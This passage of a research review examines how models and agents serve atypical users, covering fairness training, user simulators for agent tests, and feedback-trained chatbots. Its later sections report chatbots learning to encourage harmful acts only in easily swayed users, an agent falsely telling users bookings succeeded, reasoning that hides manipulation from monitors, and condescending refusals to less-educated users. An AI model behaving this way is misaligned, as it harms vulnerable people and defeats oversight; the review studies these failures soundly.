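A model can overfit a rare group when it has too few examples of it. If it memorises 56 photographs, it may learn their accidental details, and giving the photographs more weight can make this worse. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) shows how memorisation and a spurious pattern reinforce each other. In its simple setup, a model that couldn't memorise individual examples first learned the spurious pattern, then had to learn the real one to fit the exceptions. Memorising the exceptions removed that need. More examples from the rare group reduce this problem, but a larger model may memorise more easily.

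Wrong labels can mislead group DRO especially, because it gives the most weight to groups with high losses. If 20% of a rare group's labels are wrong, a model that classifies every case in the group correctly will score only 80% on it. Group DRO may then keep raising the group's weight and push the model to fit the mistakes. When Jo and colleagues corrected the mislabelled birds in Waterbirds, group DRO's average accuracy rose from 92.7% to 94.7%, and its worst-group accuracy also rose. Part of the gain may come from fairer scoring. More data can dilute random mistakes, but not consistent ones, such as a whole species labelled wrongly. Using a larger model doesn't reveal which labels are wrong.

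### Why training against attacks is a different case

Much of the research on whether robustness reduces accuracy is about deliberate attacks. In adversarial training, a program changes each training picture slightly to fool the current model, then trains the model to give the original answer anyway. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that accuracy on ordinary pictures fell as the attacks used in training got stronger. The paper argues that this drop may be unavoidable because accuracy and resistance to attack are different goals. A model can gain accuracy by adding up many faint clues, each right only slightly more often than wrong. An attacker who can change every pixel a little may be able to reverse all these clues at once, so a resistant model has to ignore them.

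*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) explains the drop in accuracy from adversarial training as a result of limited data. With few examples, a model that fits all the altered copies of them can miss the broad pattern that ordinary training would find. In experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy less as the training set grew, which suggests that the drop could disappear with unlimited data.

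Neither result is good evidence of how much accuracy a system loses by serving atypical users. Unlike attackers, these users don't tailor their behaviour to the model, and their recordings are real examples of what the system will hear. Adversarial training can lower accuracy even when there is only one group of users, whereas any accuracy lost with group DRO comes from shifting effort between groups.

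### Levelling down

A gap between groups can also close because performance falls for the better-served group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" when a method lowers that group's performance solely to reduce the disparity, and objects that it harms some people without directly benefiting anyone.

Group DRO does not directly reward making a well-served group worse, because doing so does not reduce the largest group loss. In the tuned Waterbirds comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank from 33.3 points to 2.1. The worst group's gain accounted for 27.7 points of that reduction, and the fall in average accuracy accounted for the other 3.5. By contrast, a method that minimises the gap itself can do so by making the better-served group worse.

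Using the gap to choose between models carries the same risk. Jo and colleagues list results on Waterbirds for DFR and for CnC, a method that trains a model to represent birds of the same class alike whatever the background:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 97.0% | 90.2% | 6.8 points |
| CnC | 90.9% | 88.5% | 2.4 points |

A developer who chose CnC over DFR for its smaller gap would lose 6.1 points of average accuracy and 1.7 points of accuracy on the worst-served group. A method with a smaller gap can therefore be less accurate even for the worst-served group. The comparison doesn't show that CnC is a bad method, because DFR has the advantage of using group labels.

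### Whether the gains reach other people and conditions

The results so far concern groups that developers had already identified. The claim about training extends beyond those groups, and group DRO's collapse on blond men with glasses is a bad sign for it. Still, there are reasons to expect some wider benefit from rare examples.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that models often have to memorise rare examples to be accurate. A model has memorised an example if it gives that example's label after training on it but would be unlikely to do so otherwise. Suppose only one of *n* training recordings is of a speaker with an unusual way of talking. If about 1 in *n* people talk like her, memorising her recording will help the model with them, but if she is almost unique, it will help nobody else. One recording isn't enough to tell which is true, so the model has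 to memorise it in both cases to get the benefit in the first.

Feldman calculates how much a learner's error rate rises if it does not fit training examples that are the only one of their kind. The calculation uses 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of case. The frequencies of the kinds follow Zipf's law, so the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, a learner that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

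The theory also predicts that restricting memorisation hurts rare groups most. This fits the Waterbirds results, where a strong penalty cut worst-group accuracy under ordinary training from 60.0% to 21.3%. Memorising the rare photographs had apparently helped the model classify new ones, though not enough to raise worst-group accuracy above 60.0%. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorisation can do harm when many labels are wrong.

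Feldman's argument supports only a narrow version of the training claim. He assumes that what a model learns from one member of a rare group carries over to other members of that group, and his argument gives no reason to expect benefits elsewhere. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that memorised pictures significantly improved accuracy on test pictures that looked similar. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can also combine rare features they have memorised separately. A speech recogniser that had learned from one speaker with a tremor and another with a rare accent might then do better with someone who has both. That would help people who belong to several small groups, but it is not a reason to expect better performance in traffic noise.

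For a controlled test of whether difficult examples make models more robust in general, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned paid workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages. Some earned a bonus for each question that a language model answered wrongly, and others wrote questions with no model to fool. The researchers then fine-tuned models on equal numbers of questions from the same passages. The table shows how often one of these models, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer after training on questions collected with BERT as the target, or on ordinary questions:

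| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample of questions meant to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written to fool another RoBERTa model | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (also built to defeat models) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia) | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
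| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| SearchQA (quiz questions with search results) | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |

Training on questions designed to be difficult improved results on other such questions but usually worsened them on other unfamiliar tests. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions instead, by more than 10 points on six of them.

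A likely reason is that workers who were trying to fool a model wrote an unusual mix of questions. In one comparison, 148 of the ordinary test questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT. More of the difficult questions required reasoning about numbers. The models were therefore trained more on some skills and less on others. Adding the difficult questions to an existing training set reduced the disadvantage but did not eliminate it everywhere.

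Data from atypical users need not be skewed in this way, but a company could skew it by keeping only the recordings its recogniser gets wrong. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, training on a random sample of the questions meant to fool a model usually gave better results than training only on those that did. This suggests training on all of atypical users' recordings, including those the system already understands.

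Medical imaging provides a more direct test of whether improvements for particular groups carry over to a new setting. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five alternatives that included group DRO. They mainly measured fairness by the gap between groups in how often a model missed an illness. A model trained the ordinary way to detect an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and some other methods could close such gaps in the Boston data with little loss of overall performance.

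The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that performed better overall in Boston also did so elsewhere, but fairness often did not carry over. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was as high as 0.98. But it was only weakly positive in three combinations and negative in five, meaning that in those five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

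The gap can change because a new hospital's data affect groups differently. In one example, an ordinary model trained at Stanford classified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, creating a gap of about 3 points. Balancing the two groups' error rates at Stanford could not have prevented this, because they were already almost equal.

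From the models that performed well overall, Yang and colleagues chose those whose internal features contained the least information about patients' age, race or sex. On average, this led to smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the models with the smallest gaps in the original data. Such models are less able to use these characteristics as shortcuts that stop working at another hospital. The approach is less suitable where a characteristic really affects the diagnosis, as sex does for breast cancer.

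## Language-model agents: difficult users in testing and training

Speech recognisers and image models give one output for each input, whereas an agent takes several steps and uses tools, such as a program that looks up an order or changes a booking. When an agent talks to a customer, the customer's manner can affect every step. A customer who forgets her order number or refuses to explain herself may want the same thing as a helpful one, but she gives the agent different information in a different sequence.

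Recruiting such customers to test every new version of an agent would be slow and expensive, so developers mostly use user simulators, as EVA-Bench did for its French-accented callers. These simulators are useful only if they behave enough like real people.

### How a simulated customer works

Many of these tests use τ-Bench, a set of 115 online-shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks. The simulated customer's instructions contain a goal and private facts, such as an email address or a preferred colour, which the agent has to ask for. The agent has a rulebook and tools for reading and changing the company's records. According to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the software scores the conversation as a success only if the final records match the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain all the information the customer was supposed to get.

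*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which only the customer's manner changed. The customer wants to downgrade all his business-class flights to economy and find out how much he has saved. With the usual cooperative simulated customer, the agent found five bookings, asked for permission to change them and completed the task. With a sceptical version of the same customer, who complained about having to give his details, the agent failed. In the transcript, the agent issued a command for one booking that still specified business class, then told the customer that the booking was now in economy.

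### Adding impatience or confusion

The easiest way to make a simulated user impatient is to instruct it to be impatient, but the trait tends to fade during the conversation. When He and colleagues had people compare the start and end of ten-turn conversations, the trait had faded in 94.3% of the conversations that relied on such instructions.

Their alternative changes the numbers inside the model that plays the user. They take a message and two possible replies to it, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. They run both through the model and record its average internal activity for each, *h*⁺ and *h*⁻. The difference between the two gives a direction for the trait, which they average over four such pairs:

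*v* = ¼ × [(*h*₁⁺ − *h*₁⁻) + (*h*₂⁺ − *h*₂⁻) + (*h*₃⁺ − *h*₃⁻) + (*h*₄⁺ − *h*₄⁻)]

The program adds *αv* to the model's internal activity as the model writes the user's messages, and a larger *α* makes the trait stronger. The trait faded in only 22.9% of conversations but grew stronger in 52.4%. People could tell a strongly affected user from a neutral one 97.5% of the time.

The trait labels should be interpreted with some caution. The four examples used to define confusion include a user who calls the situation "ridiculous" and another who says a link sounds like a scam and leaves. Annotators usually recognised confusion in the resulting conversations, but the "confused" user may also be angry. The other traits are impatience, scepticism and incoherence. These are moods and habits that anyone can have, so the results provide little direct evidence about people with, for example, memory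 loss or aphasia.

### How far success falls, and for which agents

He and colleagues tested four agents with and without the traits. The table shows how much each agent's success rate fell relative to its own starting point, averaged over the four traits:

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom and telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 13.2% | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.7% | 28.1% | 12.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 8.7% | 30.0% | 12.2% |
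| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 39.6% | 19.9% |

The largest fall was 62.6%, for GPT-5 with impatient retail customers. This is good evidence for the detection claim because the goals and facts stayed the same. A developer using only cooperative simulators would have seen none of these losses. However, a loss is the agent's fault only if the user would have supplied the necessary information when asked. The sceptical airline customer gave his user ID under protest, but a small language model pushed towards incoherence may sometimes leave out something essential.

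All four agents date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may do better with difficult users. But GPT-5's performance fell the most in every column, so newer models aren't necessarily less sensitive to the user's manner.

Testing the prediction claim requires ranking the models, which isn't possible from these figures because they omit most of the starting scores. If GPT-5 had started at 80% in retail and GLM-4.5 at 60%, they would have ended at about 48% and 59%, reversing their order. If GLM-4.5 had started at 45% instead, GPT-5 would have stayed ahead.

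The losses were somewhat consistent across traits. In the airline tasks, GPT-5 lost the most and GPT-4o the least with all four kinds of difficult user. In retail, GLM-4.5 lost the least with all four. An agent that copes with impatient customers may therefore also cope with sceptical ones. But part of this consistency could be an artefact, because an agent's four losses are all measured from the same starting score, and if that score was high by luck, all four would look large. The pattern also didn't hold across tasks. GPT-4o lost the least in the airline tasks but lost more than a quarter of its success rate in retail, while GLM-4.5 did much better in retail than in the airline tasks.

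Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, wrote instructions for six kinds of customer: cooperative, impatient and rude, distracted, anxious, terse, and a sceptical negotiator who asks what the catch is when a change is free. On retail tasks, the agents' average success rate fell from 0.47 with the benchmark's default user to 0.27 with this mixture. The agents' rankings under the two conditions had a correlation of 0.83.

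That is weaker support for stable rankings than it looks. The 12 "agents" were versions of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with different settings, and Bodhwani and colleagues had deliberately crippled four of them, for example by cutting off their replies or stopping them after six steps. Those four would do badly with any user. If they come last in both rankings and the order is otherwise random, the expected correlation is already about 0.67. The reported 0.83 then implies a correlation of only about 0.45 among the eight working versions, which could easily be chance with so few. So the study doesn't show whether difficult users would change a buyer's choice between two good agents.

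It does show that a test with difficult users should measure whether the agent completed the task, because satisfaction ratings are a poor indicator of success. Success was equally common with anxious users and sceptical negotiators, but a language model's estimates of their satisfaction differed by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Human ratings were no more reliable. Three annotators read 150 conversations, and 57.5% of those they rated as satisfying had failed, almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample.

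None of these results addresses the second half of the prediction claim, which concerns other distribution shifts. For agents, these could include a new rulebook, unfamiliar tools or a database that returns errors. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) built a system that can vary the user's personality and introduce faults, such as a refund tool that stops working. But their customer-support experiment with different personalities had only 19 simulations, far too few to compare how agents handle both difficult users and faults.

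### Simulated users and real ones

Seshadri and colleagues replaced the simulator with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent was always GPT-4o. The researchers first ran each of τ-Bench's retail tasks five times with simulated users and grouped the tasks by how many times the agent succeeded, from zero to five. They picked three tasks from each of these six groups, and each participant tried four of the 18 tasks.

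By design, the agent's average success rate on these tasks was 50% with simulated users. It was 45.2% with American participants. These averages were close because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users three times out of five. Across the six levels of success with simulated users, the absolute gap between simulated and human results averaged 15.1 percentage points.

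Even a perfect simulator would produce some of the first error. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so tasks chosen because the agent always failed them are usually a little easier than they look. This selection effect can't explain the second error. The agent averaged 67.8% over all the retail tasks with GPT-4o playing the user, so the middling tasks should, if anything, have looked easier on a fresh attempt.

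The researchers split the American participants into White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), according to how people described themselves. The last column gives the average gap from the simulated results:

| Participants | Success rate | Gap from simulation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
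| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference between the two American groups remained statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. This doesn't establish that dialect caused the difference, because other differences between the groups could still contribute. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was almost 19 points, though this figure is less certain because only 22 older AAVE speakers took part. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

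This is the most important finding here for the detection claim because it comes from real people. A developer who used only the simulator would have expected success about half the time, which was right for speakers of Standard American English but about ten points too high for AAVE speakers. The simulator also matched AAVE speakers worst across the six levels of difficulty. The size of that mismatch is uncertain because the measure ignores the direction of each difference, so random error inflates it. With 40 people in a group, even a perfect simulator would show a gap of about 5 points.

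The study included only one agent, so it cannot show whether an agent that served AAVE speakers better would also have been more robust in other ways.

Making the simulated customer more difficult would lower the agents' average success rate, but that rate could match the average with human customers for the wrong reasons. How difficult the simulated customer is also depends on which model plays it. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the simulator and kept the agents, tasks and six kinds of customer the same, the average success rate fell from 0.32 to 0.21. Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller effect with ordinary simulated users. GPT-4o's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that tested two agents with different simulators could mistake the effect of the simulators for a difference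 between the agents.

Default simulators also write differently from people. According to *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), real customers in retail conversations wrote 9.2 words per message on average, while the default simulator wrote 54.6 and was far more formal. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), where users and AI systems act together in virtual worlds, simulated users' messages were about as long as people's, but they sent them much more often. People mostly worked on the task without sending messages.

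A simulated user has to both sound like the kind of person it represents and make the choices that person would make. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tested this with 867 traits and 2,460 tasks, and concluded that how well a model talks in character does not show whether it acts in character. For example, a simulated bargain hunter might talk constantly about prices and then accept the first offer.

Existing checks on simulators miss many such failures. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping too early or approving broken work. Of the four existing evaluation methods they tested, none caught more than six faults, and one caught none. All four missed a simulator that favoured one agent, although this bias changed the agents' ranking.

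Zhou and colleagues then compared six simulators using records of 351 real work sessions. On two measures of realism that they designed, their own simulator behaved most like the real users, both as a group and individually. A different simulator came closest to a reference ranking of the agents, so a convincing imitation of an impatient user might still produce a poor ranking.

### The same question from different people

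An agent may do worse with some users because it misunderstands their messages. This is unlikely to explain the worse performance in an older experiment, where every user asked exactly the same questions. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Each question came after a short biography of the user, and the biographies varied in the user's education, command of English and country of origin.

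All three models were significantly less accurate on the questions about misconceptions when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English, and accuracy fell most when it described both. The effect was weaker on science questions, where GPT-4's drop with less educated users could have been due to chance.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal, it said the terminology seemed outside the user's experience in her small village. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and in fewer than 1% of its refusals to highly educated users.

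A test that changed only spelling or grammar would not reveal these failures. In ordinary use, they would appear only if the model knew or guessed the user's background, which is more likely with assistants that remember personal details. Language models wrote most of the biographies and may have exaggerated the traits, which would also exaggerate the effect. The three models tested are long out of date, but the method is still useful because it separates whether a model can answer a question from whether it does so for a particular person.

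### Training agents on more varied users

If cooperative simulators hide an agent's weaknesses in testing, training the agent on conversations with them may also leave it unprepared for difficult users. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tests a remedy called Persona Policies, which makes simulated users more varied without changing what they want. A program writes extra instructions for each simulated user, who might be told to send short messages, ignore part of a question or withhold an order number until the agent asks again.

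The researchers began with a program that could make simulated users terse, sceptical, frustrated or vague, and had a language model revise it for up to 70 rounds to produce the final instructions. Two scores guided the revisions. One came from a classifier that estimated how human each simulated conversation looked, based on 19 features such as message length and how often the user objected. The other measured how well the simulated users covered the range of behaviour in a collection of real conversations. This score got worse if a simulated user resembled no real person, or if a real person had no simulated counterpart.

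The resulting users wrote 11.4 words per message, close to the human average of 9.2. Annotators who read retail conversations judged the customer to be human in 80.4% of cases, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default simulator.

The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of an agent based on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. One copy learned only from successful conversations with the default simulator. The other learned from a mixture of those and successful conversations with the varied users. Both had the same amount of data, number of training steps and settings, so the second copy's advantage can't come from extra practice. The table shows success rates on new retail tasks with the default user and with the four difficult users that He and colleagues had defined:

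| Simulated user | No fine-tuning | Default users only | Default and varied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 65.0% | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| Sceptical | 15.0% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Incoherent | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Impatient | 15.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Confused | 20.0% | 27.5% | 40.0% |
| Average of the four difficult users | 18.1% | 21.3% | 25.0% |

The paper reports the rise from 21.3% to 25.0% as a 17% relative gain. There were 40 retail tasks, so the rise amounts to six more successes in 160 conversations, five of the six with confused users. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The paper notes that the confused users repeatedly second-guessed what had already been said, as the varied users in training also often did. The agent may therefore have learned to handle behaviour it had practised, with little benefit for other kinds of difficulty.

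When the researchers trained and tested on retail and airline tasks together, the average with difficult users rose from 31.7% to 34.1%, a relative gain of 8%. On airline tasks alone, the gain was probably larger than reported. The paper gives an average of 40.0% for the copy trained only on default users, but that copy's four scores average 33.8%, compared with 41.3% for the other copy. Most of that difference came from impatient users. Success with them rose from 30% to 50%, or four more tasks out of 20.

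Success with the default user did not fall in any of these comparisons. By contrast, Kaushik and colleagues found that training on questions written to fool a model often made models worse at ordinary questions. One likely reason for the difference is that the varied users wanted the same things as the default ones, so training with them still exercised the skills that ordinary tasks require. The training mixture also still included conversations with default users, which may have helped.

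A live study provides better evidence, because real people talked to the agents. The researchers recruited 36 participants, who completed 239 chats over 30 retail and airline tasks without knowing which copy they were using:

| | Trained on default users only | Trained on default and varied users |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
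| Participant rated the chat easy | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| Participant reported unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Tool calls per chat | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

Conversations also became about 13% longer. That may be worthwhile if the agent used the extra turns to ask before changing an order, which would also explain the drop in unwanted actions. The average number of tool calls seems to have fallen largely because there were no longer a few chats with a great many calls, since the standard deviation fell from 19.6 to 3.9. Even with the better agent, participants thought their task was complete far more often than it was.

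The copy trained on varied users did better on every outcome except length, but the study is small. If the chats are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about −5 to 19 percentage points for the gain in success and just below zero to 17 points for the reduction in unwanted actions. The real uncertainty is larger because each person took part in several chats. Within tasks, the odds of success were about twice as high for the copy trained on varied users, compared with about 1.4 times as high in the raw totals.

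The set-up may also have favoured that copy. To stop participants from typing out all their information at once, the website revealed it gradually and suggested two directions at each turn, one of which was to cooperate and the other to doubt, question or withhold something. Participants wrote their own messages and could ignore the suggestions, but the suggestions encouraged some of the behaviour that the varied users had shown in training.

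Even so, this is the most direct support for the training claim from any experiment on speech, images or agents. The training data included unusual simulated users, and real people who were not selected for being unusual seem to have got better service.

It is unclear in what sense those simulated users were atypical. They were rarer than the polite, long-winded customers in the default training data, but the researchers had selected them for resembling real people. A customer who types nine words and forgets to mention her order number is ordinary. The agent may have improved because its training now included customers like her, rather than because training on atypical users has benefits that training on typical users lacks.

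Another experiment in the paper makes this explanation more plausible. The researchers repeated the search, starting from a program that could only make users polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient. The search still produced users who caused friction, which was a normal part of the human conversations, and these users matched real people at least as well as those from the original search.

Realism may not be the whole explanation, though. One of the programs the search produced prompts the language model for "EXTREME CONTRASTS" and instructs it to avoid average users, so variety may also have helped. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that an assistant trained with simulated users who had only a crude form of impatience could learn useful ways of asking questions, and that these carried over to people. Its participants answered fewer questions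 from the trained assistant, behavior that the crude model of impatience had not been designed to reproduce.

Training a third copy of the Gemma agent could help to separate these explanations. Its simulated customers would write as briefly and informally as most people do, but would otherwise be typical. If this copy did as well in live chats as the one trained on the full range of users, the benefit would have come from realism. If it did worse, the rarer kinds of user would have contributed to the benefit.

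## Alignment: harm that reaches only vulnerable users

A speech recogniser that mishears someone with a tremor lacks a skill, but a language model can have the necessary skill and still treat someone badly because it detects who it is talking to and responds differently. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude refused the same questions far more often when a biography described the user as a less educated non-native speaker than when there was no biography. The alignment claim concerns failures of this kind. Greater ability doesn't necessarily prevent them, since a more capable model may also be better at telling users apart.

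### Learning whom to encourage

Chatbot companies train on their users' ratings because they are free and show what customers like. But a model trained this way learns to do whatever earns a thumbs-up, even if it harms the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when only a few users reward harmful replies.

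Their main experiment used a therapy chatbot. Simulated users told it about problems such as drinking, gambling or violence. Each user came with a profile, presented as the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, that gave details such as age, occupation and character traits. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. The researchers then trained it in rounds:

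1. The chatbot replied to a large number of users.
2. Another copy of Llama played each user and rated the reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely, and the updated chatbot started the next round.

When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage harmful behaviour. One user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, explained how to keep anyone from noticing, and told her she was "just borrowing against your future winnings".

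Few real populations are like this, so the researchers then made only some of the users easily swayed. These users' profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rated encouragement highly. The other profiles described independent people, who did not reward encouragement in the same way. Even when only 2% of users were easily swayed, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at even smaller percentages.

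A short calculation shows how such a small group can have this effect. Suppose that, compared with sound advice, encouragement gains *g* rating points with an easily swayed user and loses *c* points with an independent one. If *p* is the probability that a user is easily swayed, given everything the chatbot can see, encouragement raises the expected rating when

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If *g* and *c* are equal, encouragement raises ratings only when *p* is above 50%. If the chatbot could not tell users apart, *p* would be 2% for everyone, so encouragement would lower its ratings. But suppose a phrase appears in the profiles of 90% of easily swayed users and 1% of the others. Then about 65% of users with the phrase are easily swayed (0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0098)), and the chatbot gets its best ratings by encouraging users with the phrase and giving sound advice to the rest.

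Keeping only the most extreme ratings can also magnify a small group's influence. If training uses the best-rated sixteenth of conversations from all users together, a group with 2% of the conversations could supply up to 32% of the thumbs-up examples.

A chatbot can learn to target easily swayed users even when their profiles don't mention gullibility. In follow-up experiments where half the users were easily swayed, Williams and colleagues tried a version in which the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned to encourage users who liked red and not those who liked blue, and it learned this faster than it had learned to use descriptions of gullibility. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may initially make a safety-trained model more careful.

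In another version, the two kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by their later replies. It acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily swayed users. It also did so in 20% of conversations with independent users, because it could not always tell which kind of user it was talking to.

Stress testing with vulnerable users is less reliable than it sounds. A company could recruit testers who seem gullible and still find nothing wrong with a chatbot that has learned to pick its targets by their favourite colour. Ordinary testers are more likely to find the problem if the chatbot is bad at identifying its targets.

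### What the standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests of toxicity and of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. The sycophancy tests included quiz questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and requests for feedback on a poem or argument the user claims to like. The therapy chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were easily swayed scored no differently from the original model.

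One likely reason is that the tests contained no profiles of gullible users, so nothing triggered the harmful behaviour. This can't be the whole explanation, because chatbots trained only with gullible users had no need to recognise them, and their scores often barely changed either. The topics probably mattered too, since the tests covered trivia and poems, while the therapy chatbot had learned to encourage people to gamble and steal.

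The harm's rarity would matter less if testers read real conversations. Suppose a chatbot harms all of the 2% of users who are easily swayed and nobody else. Its average score is still 98%, but a reviewer who reads 149 randomly chosen conversations has a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. The reviewer also has to recognise the harm, and Williams and colleagues found that language models could identify the blatant encouragement in the therapy conversations but often missed subtler manipulation elsewhere. Outside testers usually have no access to real conversations.

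The experiment also shows that a chatbot's good behaviour with most users can be weak evidence of how it treats the rest. In image recognition, accuracy on the majority and the minority often rises together because a better model recognises images better in general. In this experiment, the ratings rewarded opposite behaviour towards the two groups, so the chatbot could improve for one while getting worse for the other.

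Two attempted remedies had mixed results. In the first, the researchers added ordinary safety examples to each round, in some cases as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved.

In the second, another language model filtered out conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped but backfired for a booking assistant whose booking tool always returned an error. The assistant learned to tell users that their bookings had succeeded when there was no filter, but with the filter it learned to talk them out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

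Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not expose the problem either. Williams and colleagues took a chatbot trained with a mix of users, 10% of them easily swayed, and asked it to write out private reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though training had never rewarded its reasoning. A monitor looking for a stated plan to manipulate the user would have missed many of these cases.

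### Larger models and real people

The experiment shows that targeted harm can develop, but not how often it does in practice. All the users were simulated, and some situations, such as a booking tool that never works, were deliberately artificial. The researchers replicated their basic finding, that training on such ratings produces harmful behaviour, in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. These models are still small and old by current standards.

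Later work supports parts of the mechanism. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* in which people preferred sycophantic chatbots to more candid ones, even when the sycophantic ones gave them bad advice. So it is realistic to assume that some users reward harmful replies. If most users do, though, training would tend to produce a chatbot that flatters everyone, which ordinary tests should detect more easily. Targeted harm requires users who differ in what they reward and who reveal that difference in some way.

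*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested whether language models learn to exploit loopholes during reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful outputs. In one of its four tasks, the loophole involved following the rules only in certain contexts. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This makes conditional misbehaviour more plausible in general, but the study did not look at vulnerable users.

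The best evidence from larger models concerns a different kind of training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They asked the models questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, sometimes adding a personal remark or a mistaken belief. In one example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model comforts him and agrees.

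The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were than those of the originals. The figures come from several separate analyses, so small differences between rows mean little.

| User's message | Extra errors |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Question with a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
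| Question with a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

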